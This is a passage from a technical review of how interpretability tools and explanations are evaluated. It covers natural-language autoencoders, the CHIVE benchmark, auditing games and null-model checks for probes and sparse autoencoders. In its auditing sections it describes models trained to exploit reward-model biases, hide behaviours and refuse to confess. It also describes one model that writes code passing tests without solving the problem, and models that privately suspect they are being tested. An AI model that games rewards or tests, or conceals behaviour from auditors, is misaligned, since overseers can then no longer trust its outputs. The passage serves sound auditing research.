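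Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, using facts about which words had appeared in the preceding text. A new NLA was right about 44% of the words it named, compared with 6% for a network without RECAP. The probe was much more reliable than the text. Given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. When an attacker put false words into the text, choosing those that least harmed the reconstruction score, the probe still ranked the claims correctly 95% of the time, while the probe for the network without RECAP dropped to 51%.

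This tests individual claims, but only those the trainers thought of in advance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. Anyone could check the facts in the experiment by reading the preceding text, but to test claims about a network's intentions in the same way, trainers would already need to know those intentions. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the network uses the facts. When Dingeto replaced the activations that contained them, the network's behaviour barely changed.

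### Evaluations for auditing

An auditor may find a text helpful even if many of its details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases of the models that score its answers, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. An AI agent with access to an NLA could work out that the model's behaviors came from exploiting these supposed biases, without seeing the training data. The result depended on the layer, as an NLA from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

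Bazzani and Mossing built smaller tests for the same purpose, using Qwen3-8B. In one group, a judge reads an NLA's texts and infers the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen answered these questions better from the NLA's texts than from the original documents, under almost all of 32 phrasings. Bazzani and Mossing take this as a sign that the activations contain knowledge that Qwen can't or won't report. But the verbaliser is a trained copy of Qwen, so it may have inferred some of the answers itself.

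In another test, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it answers the last question wrongly, the researchers remove the mark and ask again to find out whether the mark caused the mistake. A judge then has to tell from the NLA's text whether the mark was the cause. Other tests check whether the texts reveal a secret word, a concept that researchers have added to the activations, or a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

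Bazzani and Mossing changed the NLA in several ways:

- The verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, because some information is easier to read in earlier layers.
- It also receives a weighted combination of the activations at earlier tokens, which helped most with the historical period of books.
- In the last 50 rounds of training, a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the claims about the source substantially more accurate, but the NLA became worse at reporting added concepts. When the researchers used the reward throughout training, the texts became vague.
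- A separate version can read the average of up to 256 activations, which makes long transcripts cheaper to cover. Averaging helped to expose facts that Qwen had made up over several tokens, but hid secret words that showed up mainly at one token.

The first three changes together improved most of the scores, but not those for the misleading mark or the age of a blog's author.

More training didn't always help. Over 12 runs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. Between rounds 100 and 500, the scores for secret words and added concepts mostly kept rising, while those for the misleading mark and the author's age stayed flat. The scores for maths methods and historical period fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have dropped useful information to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more. Other scores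 may have stayed flat because the activations contain little more to report. This would fit other work in which NLAs didn't improve predictions of how a model's behaviour would change.

The decline in maths calls for some caution, because the judge only decided whether a method was plausible for the problem and the answer, and Qwen might have used a different one. A book's historical period has a known answer, so the decline there is better evidence that a reconstruction score can rise while the generated text loses useful information.

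### Claims about what the network is doing

A high score is evidence for a particular sentence only if the test checked that sentence.

| Test | What it checks | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | The whole text | The original activation |
| Match the text to its activation | The whole text | A record of which activation it came from |
| Answer questions from the text | The whole text, for one fact at a time | A known fact about the source or the network's behaviour |
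| Delete or change a claim and rebuild | How much one claim contributes, but not its truth | The original activation |
| Compare a claim with the source | One claim about the source | The source |
| Check a claim with a probe | One claim about a fact chosen in advance | Labels used to train the probe |
| Edit a claim and steer the network | One claim about the network | The network's behaviour after the change |

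Auditors care most about claims such as "the model suspects that this is a test", which can't be checked against the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by generating texts from activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the suspicion appeared in the texts for more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of these the model never mentioned it in its own output. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the suspicion and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state changes with these interventions. But they point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way, so the results don't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

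Editing an NLA's text and steering the model with the change tests a claim more directly. In another experiment, the system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's texts, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. The researchers conclude that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The original behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

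Šekrst and Geld suggest making this a routine check. The auditor edits one claim about the network and rebuilds the activation from the edited text. If the rebuilt vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor can steer the network with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. For example, if the network is softening bad news, steering towards "the model is deciding to be blunt" should make its next reply harsher, and steering with an equally large edit to an unrelated claim should not.

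## Testing whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

The check that Šekrst and Geld suggest tests one claim at a time. Researchers can also test an explanation as a whole, by measuring whether people or models predict the system's behaviour better after reading it. This works for anything a predictor can read, so researchers can use it to compare a list of active features with a paragraph a model wrote about its own answer.

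### Predicting with and without the explanation

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets an observer predict a system's behaviour on changed inputs. The test has four steps:

1. The system answers a question, and researchers obtain an explanation of the answer.
2. A predictor, who may be a person or a language model, sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the system will answer the changed version.
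3. The predictor reads the explanation and predicts again.
4. Researchers run the system on the changed question and score both predictions.

If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions before and after reading the explanation, then

$$\text{uplift} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}.$$

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used a test of this kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to find which explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely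 eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that it is not.

Chen and colleagues counted only the changed questions for which a reader could infer the model's answer from its explanation. For example, a reader can infer the model's answer to whether pigs can use chopsticks from "omnivores can use chopsticks", since people know that pigs are omnivores, but not from "omnivores can eat meat". Their main score, precision, is the share of these questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. In Contessa's terms, it is the share of valid inferences that are sound. Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. The explanations that people found most convincing were no more precise than the others.

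However, Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have done without the explanations, so 80% may be no improvement. A small change to a question often leaves the model's answer the same, so a reader can do well by predicting the same answer again. In one experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the changed questions replaced words such as "all" with "some". People predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 82% of the time before they saw its explanations and 84% afterwards, a gain of only two points.

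A bad explanation can't replace the no-explanation baseline. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision dropped from 83% to 38%. This shows that the test can detect a terrible explanation. But a terrible explanation is worse than none, so the 45-point gap is weak evidence of how much the good ones helped.

The same uplift is also harder to achieve when the baseline is already high. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the largest possible improvement:

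$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the uplift is 4 points and the normalised gain is 0.2, because the explanation removed a fifth of the errors. A negative value means the explanation misled the predictor.

### Finding behaviours to explain

To run this test, researchers need changed inputs whose effects they know. They often plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model's answer changes when they remove the hint. This is convenient, but the causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary use are much more varied.

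In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced a method for finding more realistic cases. They call it CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study, or target model, answers each prompt 30 times. Over 90% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
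2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to find out what causes the behaviour. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model uses the fixed question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
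4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

One investigation concerned a mistake Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made when a user asked it to explain an animation script. The script contains a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or something similar in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, which doesn't affect the computation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

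The agent's other experiments helped to narrow down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | How often Gemma gave the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
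| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |

The agent concluded that Gemma relied on what the names suggested, even though Gemma had usually done the arithmetic correctly just before stating the wrong range. This conclusion fits the results well, because the mistake became more common as the names sounded more like limits. Karvonen and colleagues still score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits, not against such conclusions, since an agent can overlook a cause.

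Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Claims with changes in between are left out, so that chance variation in 30 answers is unlikely to produce a wrong label. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" gives a true claim, and removing the rest of the script could give a false one. The request to look for bugs made the mistake less frequent by 44 points, so it is left out. The false claims are fairly hard to spot because the agent had thought each of these edits worth trying.

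The researchers took up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. They removed claims with vague causes, claims whose effects they couldn't reproduce, and claims where the edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model from Alibaba.

### Three tools and no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that explain activations. The predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had nothing else to go on. In the other conditions, it could use one tool up to five times:

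- An activation oracle answered a question about the activations in a chosen part of the conversation.
- An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens, with a written description of each.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. They repeated the experiment on Gemma with two other predictors:

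| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either.

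The researchers tried several ways to get a better result. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the prompts and settings. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the NLA's text for every token, so that it couldn't miss anything by choosing the wrong tokens. They restored the claims they had filtered out, and tried a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing before it answers. None of these changes produced any uplift. The negative result is more convincing because all four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs.

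Opus 4.8, the predictor, changed its yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims after using a tool, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". The NLA mainly made it more sceptical, raising its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowering its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63%. By our calculation, overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%.

### Texts that leave out the cause

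Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's texts to find out why they helped so little. The texts almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they hardly ever connected the two. An explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only three of 479 true claims about Gemma (0.6%). Searching the texts for every token raised the figure to only 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of which texts to read was not the only problem.

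Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found text supporting the proposed connection for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the texts contained some relevant information. But adding these clues to the baseline predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly all of that information was already apparent from the conversation.

The description of the neuron for "#" in Python comments also left out the neuron's effects. A text that mentions parameter names at one token and a range of numbers at another doesn't show that renaming the parameters would change the range. A predictor who infers this has to supply the causal connection, and could do so equally well from the conversation.

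The NLA's texts can help or mislead a predictor. In one case where they helped, Gemma had wrongly explained an odd expression in some computer-generated code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would still give this explanation if the expression appeared alone, and Gemma did. Without the NLA, the predictor expected the surrounding code to matter and gave the correct answer a probability of 0.25. The estimate rose to 0.72 with the NLA's texts, which repeated the idea of preventing optimisation at every token and never mentioned the kind of code around the expression.

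In another case, Gemma had to call a tool that looks up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's texts at this point were about famous streamers. Because xqc is one, the predictor decided that the default setting didn't matter and lowered its estimate for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

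Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the causal connection is missing. Activations may not contain it, in which case a tool would also need the network's weights or a trace of its circuits. Activations may contain it, but current tools may fail to show it. Or the predictors may need more help using the tools. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also didn't include attribution graphs, which do show how one feature contributes to another.

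### Finding behaviours that researchers have implanted

The same kinds of tools had looked more useful in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to find it. A tool's uplift is how much it improves the auditor's success. In an early game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the models that scored its answers.

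Some of this success may come from how researchers implant the behaviour. They usually train an existing model on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this leaves obvious traces in the model's activations. They ran 33 such models on random web text, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. They then converted these averages into related words and also used the averages to steer the trained model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, both the words and the steered text were full of references to cooking, even though the web text was unrelated.

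An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about cakes can do better on them by making text about cakes more likely in every context. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

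This explains much of the contrast with CHIVE. According to Karvonen and colleagues, an auditor can often find an implanted behaviour by looking for content in the tool's output that appears nowhere in the conversation. For example, if a model trained to keep the word "leaf" secret is chatting about football and the tool's output mentions leaves, that suggests the secret word. No such anomaly points to the cause of Gemma's mistake about `randomNum`, because the parameter names are already in the prompt.

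The results of auditing games are also less favourable to the tools than this contrast suggests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in some models with documents about it and in others with example conversations, then trained the models not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

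Tools that read or steer activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations. The tools made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. The best tool, which didn't use activations, had another model write many openings for the target to continue. It raised success over all the models from 35.5% to 58%.

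Some tools helped in individual cases. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two tools that only sampled text reached 15, so the agent didn't need the activations to find the bias.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to implant three harmless habits in models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often in the models' answers, whichever method was used. Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily a tool could find the habit.

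The biggest difference came from distillation, where a second model learns the habit from conversations with the first. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models, but in only 16.3% on the distilled ones. Models whose makers had mixed the habit into ordinary chat training were also among the hardest to interpret, and that kind of training is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. Distilled models may be harder to interpret because they are trained only on the first model's fairly normal conversations, and not on the usual training texts, whose unnatural style leaves its own traces in a model.

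The two studies disagree about how much it helps to mix unrelated text into the training. Minder and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the traces, even with one unrelated document for every ten. When Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of unrelated and original text, the oracles' accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four. Researchers therefore can't assume that a mixed training set makes a test realistic.

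The two kinds of test also involve different tasks. An auditor in a game has to find out what is strange about a model, and a list of unexpected topics is a good start. A predictor in CHIVE already knows what is strange and has to decide whether a particular edit would stop it. A tool could help with the first task but be useless for the second, even if nobody had trained the model artificially.

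### Models' explanations of their own answers

Explanations that models write about themselves have done better in some tests. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about another person from the same dataset who differed in at most two respects, with and without seeing the model's explanation. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the model, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

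Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car carry on and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

People may gain more confidence than accuracy from such explanations. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to 700 changed questions. Reading its explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions, accuracy rose far more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often.

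Uplift also doesn't prove that an explanation is about the system. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a second study, in which models answered questions about a passage and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers. Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, whereas reading a justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But when GPT-5 mini used Llama 3 8B's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the uplift was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

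In a related check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. They found that the replacement helped less with prediction, even if the other model was stronger, and they take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of edits. A model trained on examples of its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same examples.

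Researchers can also train a model to make its reasoning more useful to a predictor. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when a second model could use the first model's reasoning to predict its answers to changed questions. For planted hints, the training added 35 points to a score that rewards catching answers a hint had influenced and penalises false alarms. For more general changes to the questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points, so a good result with planted hints is a poor guide to how well an explanation will do elsewhere.

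Whether an explanation helps prediction may depend more on the task than on whether the explanation comes from the model itself or describes its internal units. Judging whether a patient has heart disease from nine listed facts is a much tidier task than explaining an odd mistake in a long conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models' own explanations on CHIVE's claims, with five predictors, and found no uplift there either. After training on CHIVE's investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong. The source of an explanation still matters, because a model's own explanation usually states a reason for its answer, and that reason implies what would change the answer.

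### Objections to the test

Karvonen and colleagues agree that doing well on their test has no direct use, since anyone who can run the target model can find out what an edit does by trying it. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. A tool that improves on questions with known answers would deserve more trust on these, and they regard failure as a bad sign. They also admit that the test is a good stand-in only to the extent that the causes an edit can reveal overlap with the causes auditors look for.

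We find the defence reasonable, but the tools may do worse on this test than they would in those other cases. Most of the causes in CHIVE are in the prompt, where the baseline predictor can read them. A tool can help more when the cause isn't in the conversation, as with Gemma's fixed association between an odd expression and compiler optimisation. The result is strong evidence against using these tools to explain behaviour with a visible cause, but weaker evidence about behaviour with a hidden one.

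Another objection is that the predictors could only read activations, whereas many of the best results in interpretability come from changing them. Karvonen and colleagues reply that they had to forbid this because a predictor who could edit the prompt would be running the experiment whose result it had to predict, and steering or replacing activations would come close to that. This is a good reason for the rule, but it means the result doesn't apply to tools that work by intervention.

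It is also unclear how high a predictor could score. Some edits may have effects that nobody can foresee, and if 0.81 were already close to the limit, no tool could have produced much uplift. The researchers respond that comparing each tool with the baseline is still fair to all of them, whatever the limit is. After they trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims, it matched Opus 4.8 on the filtered claims about itself and beat it by 0.015 on the full set. So there was some room for improvement, at least on the claims with vaguer causes, but nobody knows how much.

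### Proposing a cause or choosing between causes

Many researchers, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, recommend using tools such as NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses that can be tested by other means. If that is what the tools are for, testing whether a predictor can recognise the right hypothesis might miss their main benefit.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that hypotheses are scarce. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to discover the cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another, it had ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already worked out the answer itself. For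 every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model could nearly always get close within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing between guesses a more valuable skill than generating them.

The test had only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which could have influenced what they mentioned. Lindsey and colleagues had already described one of the cases, rhyme planning, in 2025, so it might have been in the models' training data. A fairer test would use new cases and descriptions written by someone who didn't know the causes.

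Sheshadri and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their auditing games. They found it easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. For instance, one model habitually wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The auditing agent saw sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but it then asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the habit.

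Both conclusions can be right, because the auditor in a game doesn't know what behaviour to look for, while the models that guessed the four causes had a description of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can be useful for scanning many conversations or for working out what is unusual about a specially trained model. Their objection applies when someone has already noticed a behaviour and wants to know its cause. A tool should then have to produce correct causes that a language model doesn't find from the conversation alone. Researchers could measure this by giving both the same number of guesses.

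## Checking that a good score means something

An explanation can score well even if the network contains nothing like the mechanism it describes. To check for this, researchers can run the same analysis on a null model, a system they know lacks the mechanism. If the null model scores just as well, the score isn't evidence for the mechanism.

### A sentiment detector in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the standard way. They found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers so many places that a few will match any pattern by chance, and the standard analysis didn't correct for this.

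The paper repeats the demonstration with a copy of BERT that has random weights and so has learned nothing about language. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and its activations were averaged over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in its layers correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real relation. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

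The correlations are probably luck. An analysis of 20 directions in each of 12 layers includes 240 tests, and about 12 of them will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, and according to the paper, the correlations probably wouldn't remain significant after one.

The probe succeeds for a different reason, which no such correction removes. Negative and positive reviews tend to use different words, such as "terrible" and "wonderful", and even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations. A probe can learn to match these activations to the sentiment labels even though the network itself does nothing with sentiment.

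### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues examined whether the usual scores for descriptions can tell trained networks from random ones. They took Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | They used the model's weights from before training. |
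| Fully randomised | They replaced all the weights with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. |
| Randomised except for the embeddings | They did the same but kept the learned vectors that stand for each token. |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. |

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B then described the features, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The trained and random networks had similar scores, while a typical feature in the control scored about 0.5, roughly the same as guessing. For example, a feature for the word "record" in a randomised network scored 0.969, and one for "black" in the trained network scored 0.993.

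A random network can have a feature for "record" because the word enters the network as the same vector every time, and the random weights then produce similar activations. The autoencoder only has to find the direction they share. In the control, the word enters as a different vector each time, so the activations have no shared direction.

The features of the two kinds of network differed in a way that the average score didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in randomised ones, where most features responded to only one token or a few. Some features of the trained network were active on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One responded to the beginnings of surnames, such as "Dun" in "Dunham", and scored 0.900. Heap and colleagues therefore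 conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove autoencoders have found learned computations, not that they find nothing of interest in trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The baseline also did about as well as the ordinary autoencoder (0.73 against 0.72) at changing one fact in a model's output without disturbing others, such as making the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

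This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The comparison still shows that the usual scores depend only weakly on how much an autoencoder has learned.

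Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

### How to run a null comparison

A null comparison has four steps:

1. Run the analysis on the real network and record its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy on new text.
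2. Choose a kind of null model and make $B$ examples of it.
3. Run the whole analysis on each example and record its score, $T_b$.
4. Calculate the p-value from the number of null scores that are at least as high as the real one.

The choice of null model matters because each kind removes something different:

| Null model | What it rules out if the real network scores clearly higher |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The score comes from the input text and the network's architecture alone. |
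| Random weights, but the original embeddings | The learned embeddings already contain everything that the score measures. |
| One block of layers with new random weights | The score doesn't depend on what this block has learned. |
| A random rotation of one layer's activations | Any other set of axes would have done as well as the actual neurons. |
| Shuffled labels | The method can fit any labels equally well. |
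| A partly trained version | The network had already learned enough by that stage of training. |

A poorly chosen null can make the comparison useless. An ordinary linear probe does equally well after a rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match. The rotation is therefore a good null for claims about individual neurons, but not for claims about what a whole layer contains. Shuffling the labels wouldn't have revealed the problem with the probe on the random BERT either, because the probe had found a real relation between words and sentiment.

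"The whole analysis" includes every choice the researcher made by looking at the results. Someone who trained probes on 12 layers and reported the best one has to do the same for each null model. Otherwise, they are comparing the best of 12 attempts on the real network with a single attempt on each random one.

The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

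If the real network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $B + 1$ scores. It would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 null runs, the smallest p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single null model that matches the real network raises it above 0.05, to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 runs, the smallest p-value is about 0.0099, and up to four null models can match the real network before it exceeds 0.05.

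*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three probing results, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment were more accurate than guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but they weren't significantly more accurate than probes on random networks in any layer. Their accuracy therefore isn't good evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though it may have. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

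The third result came from probing Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. That figure fell to about 38% after random layers and rose slightly after trained ones. By the last layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so it had learned something about location, but most of what the probe read there was already available from the place names.

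Such a test is easy to pass, even with a wrong description. If a neuron responds to any southern state, the description "Texas" is wrong, but it would still easily outscore descriptions of a random network.

### Four ways for a result to fail

The paper distinguishes four failures that researchers often group together as "fragility". We have added the remedy for misspecification:

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
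|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the random seed, the sample of text or the settings, or disappears after a correction for multiple tests. | Use more data, correct for the number of tests and report the uncertainty. |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind makes many mistakes. | Permit other kinds of explanation. |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well. | Add queries on which they disagree, or restrict the permitted explanations for a stated reason. |
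| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score answers a different question from the one the claim is about. | Measure what the claim is about, or weaken the claim. A null model often exposes the problem. |

The random BERT shows two of these failures. The correlations are examples of estimation error. Using the probe's accuracy to claim that the network "computes sentiment" would be a mismatch, because that accuracy measures only whether sentiment can be read from the activations.

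More data reduces estimation error but does not fix non-identifiability. If two explanations give the same answers to every query, a larger sample only shows more precisely that they are tied. The paper regards this as the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two sources. With probes and sparse autoencoders, many models can fit the same activations, and restricting the permitted models helps. With ablations and circuits, the network may have several mechanisms that are each sufficient, in which case researchers need more informative interventions.

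### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

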